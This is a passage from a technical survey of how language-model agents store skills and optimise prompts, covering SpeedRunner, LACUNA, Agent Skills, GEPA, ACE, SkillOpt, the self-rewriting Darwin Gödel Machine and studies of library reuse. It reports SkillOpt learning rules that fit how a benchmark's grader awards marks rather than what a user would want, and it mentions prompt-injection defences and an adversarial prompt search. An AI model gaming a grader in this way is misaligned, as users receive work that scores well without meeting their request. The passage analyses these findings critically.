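cost = 0.75 × N_new + 0.075 × N_cached + 4.50 × N_output

Each N is a number of tokens in millions. N_new counts input the provider processed afresh, N_cached counts input it had saved from an earlier call, and N_output counts text the model wrote. The totals include a share of the cost of revising the library. At these prices an output token costs sixty times as much as a cached input token, so rereading old instructions can cost much less than reasoning through the same steps again.

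SpeedRunner was the only agent whose costs fell as it learned. In BabyAI, the amount of text it wrote fell to about an eighth of ReAct's, and its success rate was nearly 100%, compared with about 67% for ReAct. In ScienceWorld, it did about as well as the prose agent and cost less. In Crafter, it unlocked the most achievements, though no agent averaged more than 30% of them, and it wrote less than a third as much text as the prose agent or ASI.

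ASI's costs rose in all three worlds, so storing code did not save money by itself. Its functions rarely called one another, and the agent still had to work out how to combine them. SpeedRunner, by contrast, wrote functions such as `solve_sequential_mission` that often let the agent finish an episode with one or two calls. Its Crafter library averaged about 22 functions, compared with more than 1,000 for Voyager.

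The researchers also trained agents on ScienceWorld's electricity tasks, then on its classification tasks, and finally tested them on electricity again. Compared with before the switch, SpeedRunner's success rate on electricity fell by 3.3 percentage points, but its costs fell by 27.1%. ASI's success rate rose by 4.4 points and its costs rose by 40.6%. The prose agent's success rate fell by 5.6 points and its costs rose by 6.8%.

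The study doesn't fully separate the effect of code from other differences between the agents. The model that rewrote the prose agent's prompt had to read recent trajectories in its context, whereas SpeedRunner's coding agent could search all of them. In Crafter, the stores of the other three learning agents outgrew the context limit, and their updates changed nothing after that. SpeedRunner used considerably more tokens in all three worlds when the researchers stopped it from running code while studying trajectories, so some of its savings come from better analysis of past attempts.

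The results also depended on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, the prose agent had a significantly higher success rate than SpeedRunner in all three worlds, and with Qwen-3.5-27B it did better in ScienceWorld. Huang and colleagues suggest these models were already capable enough that handing too many decisions to code made them perform worse. SpeedRunner still used fewer tokens, and in Crafter it cut Gemini's model calls by 94% over the course of training.

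Prose doesn't always cope better with surprises, because code can also adapt between episodes if the agent keeps editing it. When the researchers doubled the number of zombies in Crafter, the prose agent with GPT-5.4-mini lost its advantage over ReAct, while SpeedRunner kept its own by revising its combat functions. These results aren't direct evidence about office or software work, since all the tests were simulations and the researchers couldn't afford to run larger coding benchmarks.

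### Programs that leave gaps for the model

A single skill can also combine code and prose. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of writing agents in the programming language Scala in which a program can leave gaps for a model to fill. The programmer writes `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in ordinary language and `T` is the type of result the program needs, such as a number or a list of names. When the program reaches the gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks the code before any of it runs.

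Tools in LACUNA are ordinary functions, so a skill can be a function with fixed inputs and outputs and a gap inside. A skill for finding duplicate invoices might contain this:

```
def sameDelivery(a: Invoice, b: Invoice): Boolean =
  agent("Do these two invoices bill for the same delivery?")
```

The rest of the skill could load the invoices, pair them up and write the report the same way each time. Only the comparison would need the model, which could write different code for invoices with a different layout. The type `Boolean` requires this code to return true or false, so it can't return an explanation that the rest of the program can't use.

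If the check fails, the model gets the compiler's error messages and tries again. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an account has a balance of 100, and the model writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence where the program needs a number. In many systems the subtraction would take effect before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects all of the code, so the next attempt still starts with a balance of 100.

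The compiler also rejects code that refers to an unavailable tool or passes a tool the wrong type of input. With an optional extension, it can restrict which files, network connections and other resources the code may use. This protects against some malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because the model's code can only use what the program has already made available.

Type checks cannot guarantee a correct answer. `sameDelivery` could pass them and still return "true" for two unrelated invoices. Code that passes can also fail halfway through, for example if a website stops responding, and LACUNA's guarantee covers only code that it rejects before running.

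On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the pieces of code the model wrote, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about the same as the baseline agent. These results suggest the checks don't make a capable agent worse, but they aren't evidence that typed skills improve its success rate.

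### The Agent Skills format

Most skills that people share between products have a looser structure. Anthropic introduced its Agent Skills format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Each skill is a folder containing a file called `SKILL.md`, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain reference documents and programs. An example in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* includes guidance on a company's documents and slides and a script called `apply_template.py`. Another of Anthropic's examples helps Claude fill in PDF forms, which it could already read but had limited ability to edit.

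An agent with many skills can't keep all of their instructions in its context, so it loads them in stages. Nigam and Saboo (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, a guide to Google's Agent Development Kit, give typical sizes:

1. At the start, the harness puts the name and description of every skill in the context, at about 100 tokens per skill.
2. When the agent chooses a skill, it loads the instructions, which should take up less than 5,000 tokens.
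3. If the instructions refer to another file, such as a style guide, the agent loads that file when it needs it.

Nigam and Saboo estimate that an agent with ten skills starts with about 1,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 10,000 tokens of instructions, roughly 90% fewer. Loading one skill adds 1,000 tokens of instructions, which brings the total to about 2,000.

Here the model chooses a skill by reading the list of descriptions, whereas Voyager found skills by comparing vectors. The model can therefore overlook a good skill if its description is vague. For example, if the description is only "helps with documents", the agent may never open the instructions for filling in a form.

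Scripts in a skill folder also need a safe place to run. In Cloudflare's version, developers have to turn on script execution. By default, a script can read the agent's working files but can't change them or use the network, and it must finish within 30 seconds. These limits reduce the damage a bad script can do, but its output can still be wrong.

### Agents that write new skill files

The guide to Google's kit also describes a "skill factory", in which an agent writes new skills while it is running. The developer defines a skill called `skill-creator` in the agent's code. This skill contains instructions for writing other skills, along with the format's specification and a finished example. If a user asks for a skill for finding security weaknesses in Python code, the agent loads `skill-creator`, reads the specification and example, and writes a new `SKILL.md`. The one in the guide covers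 input checks, authentication and cryptography, and includes an instruction to rank problems by severity. Other products that support the format can use the same file.

This process starts with a request, whereas ASI starts with a successful attempt. The agent may never have reviewed any Python code, so the new skill may contain only what the model already knew about security, not anything learned from experience. Writing that knowledge down could still make reviews more consistent.

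The skill factory also has no built-in acceptance test. Under the rules in `skill-creator`, names can have up to 64 characters, files can have up to 500 lines, and steps should be clear, but a file can meet all these rules and still contain bad advice. Nigam and Saboo recommend that a person review each generated skill and developers test it before deployment. For the security skill, a developer could collect programs with known weaknesses and check whether the agent finds more of those weaknesses with the file than without it.

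## Can rewriting the prompt or the surrounding program do the work of training?

A developer could score the security skill file by running the skill on programs with known weaknesses, then use prompt optimization to raise the score. Prompt optimization follows the same general steps as training, but it changes the file's text instead of the model's weights.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, cover both with one formula. A system Φ has prompts Π and weights Θ. For each task x it receives a score μ, which may depend on grading material m, such as a correct answer or a set of tests. The aim is to

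maximize over Π and Θ: E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ], using at most B rollouts

Here E is the average over tasks of the same kind, and a rollout is one scored attempt. GRPO searches over Θ, prompt optimizers search over Π, and some systems also search over the program around the model.

### Keeping every prompt that is best at something

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) starts with a simple prompt and builds up a pool of alternatives. If the system has several prompts, perhaps one for writing search queries and one for summarizing the results, GEPA works on them in turn. Each round has five steps:

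1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and runs the system on three training examples.
2. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt and, where it can, an explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. The system tries the same three examples with the new prompt. If the score does not rise, GEPA discards the prompt.
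5. If the score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The choice in step 1 matters a good deal. An optimizer that always revises the best prompt so far can spend its whole budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA instead looks for candidates that hold the top score on at least one validation example. Suppose the pool contains three prompts:

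| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

A leads on three examples and B on one, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. It never picks C because C doesn't lead on any example, even though C has a better average than B. B contains something A lacks that works on example 4. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

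The resulting prompts read like advice to a new colleague. Agrawal and colleagues optimized one system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its original prompt for the second search named only the inputs and the output. GEPA added an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

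### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B for both. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, from 500 training steps with twelve attempts at each of four examples. The scores are on test questions that neither method had used.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
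| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking personal data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (obeying exact rules about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

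GEPA's average was 6 points higher, with about a sixth of the rollouts. The "up to 35x fewer" in the paper's abstract is the figure for IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates on the validation set, and it needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. These counts exclude the calls in which a model reflects on the failures.

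The lead is more solid on some tasks than on others. It amounts to 57 of the 300 test questions on HotpotQA, far more than chance would produce, but less than one question on LiveBench-Math. GRPO's six-point win on AIME-2025 is also narrow, since it amounts to less than two of the test's 30 questions (each asked five times).

GEPA also had more information to learn from. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where its lead was largest, its feedback listed the documents that the system still had to find, whereas GRPO received only a number. The two methods therefore differed both in where they stored what was learned and in how much information they received about each mistake. The comparison is good evidence that explanations make learning faster, but weaker evidence that a prompt is a better place than the weights to store what was learned, because a training method could in principle use the same explanations.

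The training may also have been too light. Most of the GRPO experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues tried full training on only one task, a simpler version of HoVer, and found a similar gap. They tried several GRPO settings by hand, but note that recent projects often use hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point, so a longer or better-tuned run might have done considerably more.

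GEPA's prompts also helped a model they weren't written for. The ones written for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, by 9.0 points. Prompts that GEPA optimized directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.2 points.

### A playbook that changes one entry at a time

GEPA writes a whole new prompt at every step. This works for a page of instructions but can go badly wrong with a long record of lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, the system in which a model revises its memory after each problem. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as handling email and files. After 60 steps the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell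 to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

ACE stores its lessons in a playbook of separate entries, which the model never rewrites in full. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of content (a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake) and counters for how often it helped or misled the model. The same model fills three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which entries were useful. As the Reflector, it draws lessons from the attempt. As the Curator, it turns those lessons into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, leaving the text of the other entries unchanged, and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

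With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the basic agent averaged 42.4% on AppWorld, compared with 46.4% with GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. ACE also used fewer rollouts than GEPA, 357 against 1,434. When Zhang and colleagues removed ACE's Reflector and its repeated passes over the training tasks, the score was still 55.1%, so a simpler version that kept a growing playbook achieved most of the gain.

AppWorld suits this method because the agent must remember many details about how each app behaves. Zhang and colleagues accept that other tasks need much less detail. The Game of 24, for instance, may need only one reusable rule, so a long playbook would add nothing.

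ACE also needs a signal of whether an attempt worked. On AppWorld, it scored 57.2% without being given the correct answers, because an agent can see whether its code ran. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such signal. On that task, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it learned from one test item after another with the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them, because the playbook filled up with wrong lessons.

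A long playbook costs less to reuse when the provider caches input tokens from earlier calls. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%.

### A skill file as the thing trained

SkillOpt borrows much more from ordinary training. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, treat a single skill document as the equivalent of the weights and split the tasks into three sets. The optimizer learns from the training set D_tr, accepts or rejects edits on the selection set D_sel, and leaves the test set for the final score. Of all the candidate skills C it produces, it keeps

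s* = argmax over s in C(D_tr) of the mean score on D_sel

The target model attempts a batch of about 40 training tasks with the current skill. A second model, the optimizer, reads the attempts in groups of eight, keeping failures and successes separate. Groups are more likely to reveal a habit, such as never checking what a tool returned, whereas a single failure often leads to a fix for one odd case. The optimizer proposes passages to add, delete or replace, then merges and ranks the proposals.

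Three controls then limit what happens to the file:

- The edit budget allows at most four edits in a step, falling to two later on. It plays the part of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.
- The validation gate runs the edited skill on the selection set and accepts it only if the score is strictly higher than before. A tie counts as a failure.
- The rejected-edit buffer records edits that failed and how much they lowered the score, and the optimizer reads it before proposing more. SkillOpt empties the buffer after each pass through the training set.

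After each of the four passes, the optimizer also compares the old and new skills on the same 20 tasks and writes longer-term guidance into a protected part of the file. It also keeps notes on which kinds of edit have tended to work, but the agent never receives them. After training, the optimizer is no longer used, and the agent simply reads a file of 300 to 2,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt with seven models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which served as both target and optimizer.

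| Benchmark | No skill | Human-written skill | GEPA | SkillOpt | Gain over no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 | 39.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets with code) | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 | 38.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple-choice mathematics) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 66.9 | 29.3 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 12.4 |
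| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 | 11.9 |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 9.6 |
| Average | 58.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 23.5 |

A short file produced a gain of 23.5 points, but a document written by a person already provided about 15 of them. On office documents and spreadsheets, the model mostly lacked instructions, and reasonable instructions from any source helped a lot. On the mathematics benchmark, by contrast, human advice barely helped, while SkillOpt gained 29.3 points with a single accepted edit.

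The rules suggest that some of the improvement is knowledge of how the benchmark gives marks, which would be much less useful in other work. For the mathematics questions, one rule tells the model to rank the options by the strength of the theorem and to prefer a justified stronger result to a true but weaker one. This helps with questions that ask for the strongest true statement, but it would not help anybody prove a theorem. For spreadsheets, another rule tells the model to write finished values into the cells even when the task mentions a formula, because the grader reads the values, though an office worker who asked for a formula would probably want one.

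### How reliable the gains are

SkillOpt's headline scores on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench match the best results from the paper's experiments with different edit budgets and schedules. The default settings gave 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3. Yang and colleagues say all their reported scores come from the test set, so they may have chosen the settings using test results. Using the default scores instead would lower the average gain from 23.5 points to about 22, which would not change the main finding.

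It is harder to tell which of the controls matter. Removing the edit budget lowered the mathematics score by 4.0 points, and removing the buffer lowered it by 2.4. But what appears to be the same default setting scored 61.3 in one experiment and 56.5 in another, so differences of this size could be noise. Removing the longer-term guidance and the private notes had a much larger effect, lowering the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5 to 55.0.

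Like any repeated test, the gate can accept a useless edit by chance. Suppose the selection set has 40 tasks, and the current skill usually solves 24 of them, give or take two. If the optimizer proposes 20 edits that make no difference, the luckiest will probably score about 28 and pass. A later edit that raises the average to 26 will then usually fail, because it has to beat that lucky score of about 28.

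*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. It examined nine skills that several optimizers, including SkillOpt, had learned with a DeepSeek model on agent tasks. For seven of them, the difference in success rate between the learned skill and the starting skill was smaller than the difference between two runs of the starting skill. Every learned skill also increased the number of input tokens the agent read, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.43. Only five of 59 edits maintained the success rate on the development tasks without adding tokens. The paper recommends accepting a skill only if its gain is larger than lucky selection alone would produce, and preferring the one that uses fewer tokens when two skills are about equally good.

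These results suggest that an agent with adequate instructions may gain little from further optimization. The large gains on spreadsheets and office documents still stand, but there GPT-5.5 started far below what a page of instructions made possible. The Decoder's *Microsoft's SkillOpt boosts GPT-5.5 by using nothing but a trained Markdown file* reports that SkillOpt needs a reliable automatic score and that a single document may be too little for a very varied job. *MOSCOPT* (2026) addresses the second limit by training several skills together with the rule that chooses between them. It also gives each skill its own buffer of rejected edits.

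### The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own program

A prompt is only one part of a harness. Most of the rest is code, which a coding agent can edit. The idea of a self-improving program is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang and Hu who built ACE) tests changes instead of requiring a proof that they will help.

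Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of coding agents. At the start the archive holds one simple agent, built around a frozen model, with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
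3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents face up to 200.
4. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last rule helps keep the search from getting stuck. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad change made all later progress harder. The results were also worse when the original agent made every modification, which suggests that the rewritten agents had become better at modifying agents.

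After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults in Python projects. On Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. About a third of the gain therefore did not carry over to the wider set. Zhang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for all of SWE-bench Verified, so the 50.0% may be inflated for the same reason.

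The agent learned to view files a few lines at a time and replace short passages instead of whole files. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Making several attempts uses more computation on every task, so some of the gain comes from that extra computation.

The rewritten harness helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten one solved 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than the older model with the original crude tools, so the tools were evidently limiting it. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, close to the 30.7% solved by an agent evolved on Polyglot itself. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the original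 agent's 20.0%.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of that went to testing, since each of the 80 agents had to attempt dozens of tasks. Optimizing prompts is usually far cheaper. Agrawal and colleagues paid $86 for all their GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems keep the archive and change how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent with a mediocre benchmark score may still be an excellent starting point. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience across branches of the family tree. The paper estimates that a full run of either its own system or the DGM, under the same conditions, costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

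People wrote the DGM's rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, and its agents cannot change them. Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses work that has no ready-made test by evolving agents together with their evaluators. One run produces a paper writer and two reviewers, and another produces a prover and a grader.

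*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports the highest scores among these successors, 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. That system uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Another 2026 system, by Wang and colleagues, reached 56.7% on the same 60 tasks. These scores can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems use different models and a better model starts from a higher score. The small number of tasks also adds uncertainty, with a standard error of about 5 points at 78.3%. The increase over the same model's starting agent would measure the effect of self-rewriting much better than the final score does.

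Overfitting is also a concern. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, one of the changes behind the best agent, called `docutils_debug`, added 10 percentage points. Judging by the name, the agent built a tool for Docutils, a Python library for processing documentation that happened to matter in its test set. AIDE², another recent system, guards against overfitting by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

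### What these methods share with training, and what they don't

Optimizing text can replace training when a capable model needs to learn the conventions of a task, such as what input the tools accept, where to look for information, and what form the answer should take. There is less evidence that it can give a model harder abilities. On AIME-2025, Qwen3-8B gained 4.7 points from GEPA and 10.7 from GRPO. But GPT-4.1 Mini gained 10 points from GEPA on the same problems, so a stronger model may benefit more from optimized text.

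Text optimization and training both need examples and a score, and both optimize for whatever the score rewards. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) notes that SkillOpt's gate will keep an edit that serves a harmful objective if the score counts that as success. More examples help text optimizers much as they help training. SkillOpt reached 47.5% on SpreadsheetBench with one training example and 78.0% with the full training set. On SearchQA, where there was less to learn, a fifth of the examples was enough.

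Text optimizers can nevertheless work with very little data, because the model already understands language. SkillOpt had 35 training tasks for the mathematics benchmark and 39 for ALFWorld, plus those it used for selection. A sentence such as "check the header row first" changes the model's behaviour on every spreadsheet at once, whereas reinforcement learning may need many attempts to find the same habit. Part of what looks like learning from experience can be knowledge from a stronger model. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4-nano gained 19.0 points from a skill that GPT-5.5 had edited and 11.9 from one it had edited itself.

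The same kind of search can also produce a reusable prompt while working on particular problems. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for an AMD chip, and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware the programs used. Ten rounds of correction per program gave an average of 4.25%. GEPA, searching for better prompts across the whole set, raised this to 30.52%. The original agent reached 26.85% with a single prompt from that search, so most of the gain remained without further searching. All of these figures are for the programs on which GEPA had searched, so they don't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

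Readability is the advantage that developers mention most. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists it alongside lower cost, easier reuse and freedom from catastrophic forgetting. A person can find and delete the rule about formulas in SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill, but not a rule that training has spread over billions of weights. Still, people who can read an instruction can't always predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that GEPA searched for harmful prompts that still described the task correctly. It found one that added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the instructions instead of a number.

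A prompt also holds far less than a network. SkillOpt's longest file is 1,995 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights. A longer file can hold more, as ACE's playbooks do, but the model then has to pick out the entries that matter. The prompts in GEPA's experiments were short, but everything the model read and wrote in one call still had to fit into 16,384 tokens.

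## Do the gains come from reusing skills or from extra computation?

An agent with a skill library does more computation than one without, because it also writes, tests, searches for and reads skills. Each of these steps is another chance to solve the problem, so a higher score doesn't prove that the agent reused anything. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, re-ran three published systems and concluded that extra computation may explain most or all of the reported gains. Three of the same researchers had found in a 2024 workshop paper that two of these systems rarely reused what they stored.

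### What counts as reuse

In Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' terms, an agent uses a stored item if the item appears in the solution to at least one problem. It reuses the item if the same item also appears in the solution to another problem, so an item found in n + 1 solutions counts as n reuses. Soft reuse means copying an item with edits, as a programmer might adapt an old script. They measured the overlap between a stored lemma L and a proof P as

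soft_use(L, P) = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A lemma that appears in full in the proof scores 1, regardless of what else the proof contains.

A tool used for only one problem is a form of inference-time compute. If the agent had run its invoice program on Monday and never again, saving the program would have made no difference. Writing it would still have helped with Monday's invoices, but only by having the agent spend more computation on them.

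Extra attempts can also look like learning. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a proof checker recognises a correct proof. After k independent attempts, the chance of at least one proof is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 45% for sixty. A system that makes sixty attempts could therefore score about 35 percentage points higher than a baseline that makes ten, even if its skill library is empty.

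### What three systems reused

LEGO-Prover translates mathematical proofs from English into a formal language that the program Isabelle can check. One group of processes retrieves lemmas from a shared library, writes proofs and requests further lemmas that might help. In parallel, another group proves and revises the requested lemmas and adds them to the library. The baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, translates proofs without a library.

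TroVE answers questions about mathematics and tables by writing Python. It produces fifteen answers to each question: five without the library, five that can call library functions and five that create a new function. It picks the final answer by majority vote and uses simple rules to choose which functions to keep. The original baseline uses a majority vote over only five answers.

AgentOptimizer builds its library before testing. A model adds, revises and deletes functions to improve results on a set of training problems, and the agent can then call those functions on test problems. AgentOptimizer's baseline is ReAct with access to Python.

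The table shows what happened to the lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved in its successful attempts, totalled over three runs.

| Model | Lemmas in the prompts | Named in at least one proof | Named in more than one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 231 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 583 | 47 | 1 |

Only four of these 1,583 lemmas from the new runs appeared by name in a second proof. Reuse was similarly rare in the logs released from the original LEGO-Prover experiments, at six of 1,233 lemmas.

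One of the lemmas shows why:

∏_{k<n} (2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k)) = 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n)

For n = 2, this gives 5 × 13 = 81 − 16 = 65. One theorem's proof copied the lemma almost word for word (a soft-use score of 0.96), but hardly any other theorem would need it.

Soft reuse was also hard to find. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues required an overlap of 0.7, almost no problem shared a lemma with another problem, although many drew on a lemma of their own. Because a paraphrased lemma would score low on this measure, they also used embeddings to compare meanings, and found that lemmas tended to be much closer to one proof than to any other.

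TroVE and AgentOptimizer did reuse their functions. On TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, TroVE with Llama 3.1 reused `sum_column` 2,326 times in correct attempts. Most of TroVE's functions were about as simple as `sum_column`, and some were wrong. For example, `is_cube` tests whether x³ equals x, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1. On the MATH benchmark, TroVE learned no functions for geometry or intermediate algebra in any run.

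AgentOptimizer's functions did more. One calculates the volume, slant height and lateral surface area of a cone. On geometry problems, the agent using GPT-4o produced 154 correct solutions, with 44 recorded reuses of library functions. The most used function was called `solve_math_problem_fixed`, which suggests that it wasn't specific to geometry.

### Giving the baseline the same budget

Researchers often compare a library system with its baseline over the same number of rounds, as in the Voyager experiments, even if one system uses far more computation per round. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues instead compared systems by the total price of the tokens they used, or by the number of tokens for open models. LEGO-Prover used 6 to 14 times as much computation per round as its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, so they also scored LEGO-Prover after fewer rounds, when it had used about as much computation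 as the baseline.

| Model | LEGO-Prover, full run | Baseline | LEGO-Prover at the baseline's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% ($125.4) | 23.1% ($22.9) | 23.8% ($22.6) |
| o3-mini | 27.8% ($218.0) | 19.4% ($16.5) | 15.3% ($17.4) |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6% (109.0M tokens) | 20.8% (7.0M) | 15.3% (6.5M) |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.8% ($69.9) | 35.9% ($12.1) | 17.5% ($11.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% (242.9M tokens) | 8.2% (40.5M) | 15.7% (38.9M) |

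With GPT-4o, a six-point lead shrank to less than one point. With o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, the lead became a deficit that was small in absolute terms. To save money, the researchers ran these two models on only a tenth of the test set, so each problem counts for about four points.

Stopping LEGO-Prover early could put it at an unfair disadvantage if its library needs time to grow. The researchers therefore also ran the baseline until it had spent about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run, except with o3-mini, where this was too expensive. The baseline generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout.

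Llama 3.1 was the exception, solving nearly twice as many problems with LEGO-Prover as with the baseline on the same budget. LEGO-Prover stayed ahead even when the baseline got a larger budget. But when the researchers blocked only the sharing of lemmas between problems, the score was 30.9%, compared with 29.0% with sharing, so reuse can't have been the reason for the gain. The researchers suggest that the model may be better at refining a proof than at writing one from scratch.

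TroVE's results were more mixed. When the baseline also voted over fifteen answers, TroVE with CodeLlama still led on four of seven MATH subjects. Its largest lead was in precalculus (20.4% against 15.4%), but it had learned only one precalculus function across all the runs in which the researchers studied reuse. With Llama 3.1, the baseline scored higher on nine of the ten test sets, including TabMWP, where it scored 64.1% against TroVE's 57.2%. TroVE had called its stored functions thousands of times on TabMWP, so even frequent reuse doesn't guarantee a benefit.

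AgentOptimizer scored lower than ReAct, so there was no gain to attribute to either skill reuse or extra computation. On geometry with GPT-4o, it scored 64.2% and cost $11.22, while ReAct scored 66.3% and cost $1.28. On precalculus, it scored 61.7% to ReAct's 63.3% and cost about six times as much.

### Can later tasks repay the cost?

An obvious reply is that much of AgentOptimizer's bill went towards building a library, which an operator has to do only once. *Librarian Agents* (2026), which studies models that organise documents for later questions, gives a formula for spreading such a cost:

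T(q) = B/q + A

Suppose a library costs B to build and is used for q tasks, each of which costs A with the library and V without it. The library saves money once q exceeds B/(V − A), provided that A is less than V. For example, a library that costs $10 to build and cuts the cost of a task from 10 cents to 6 breaks even after 250 tasks. If reading the library instead raises the cost of a task to 12 cents, the library never breaks even.

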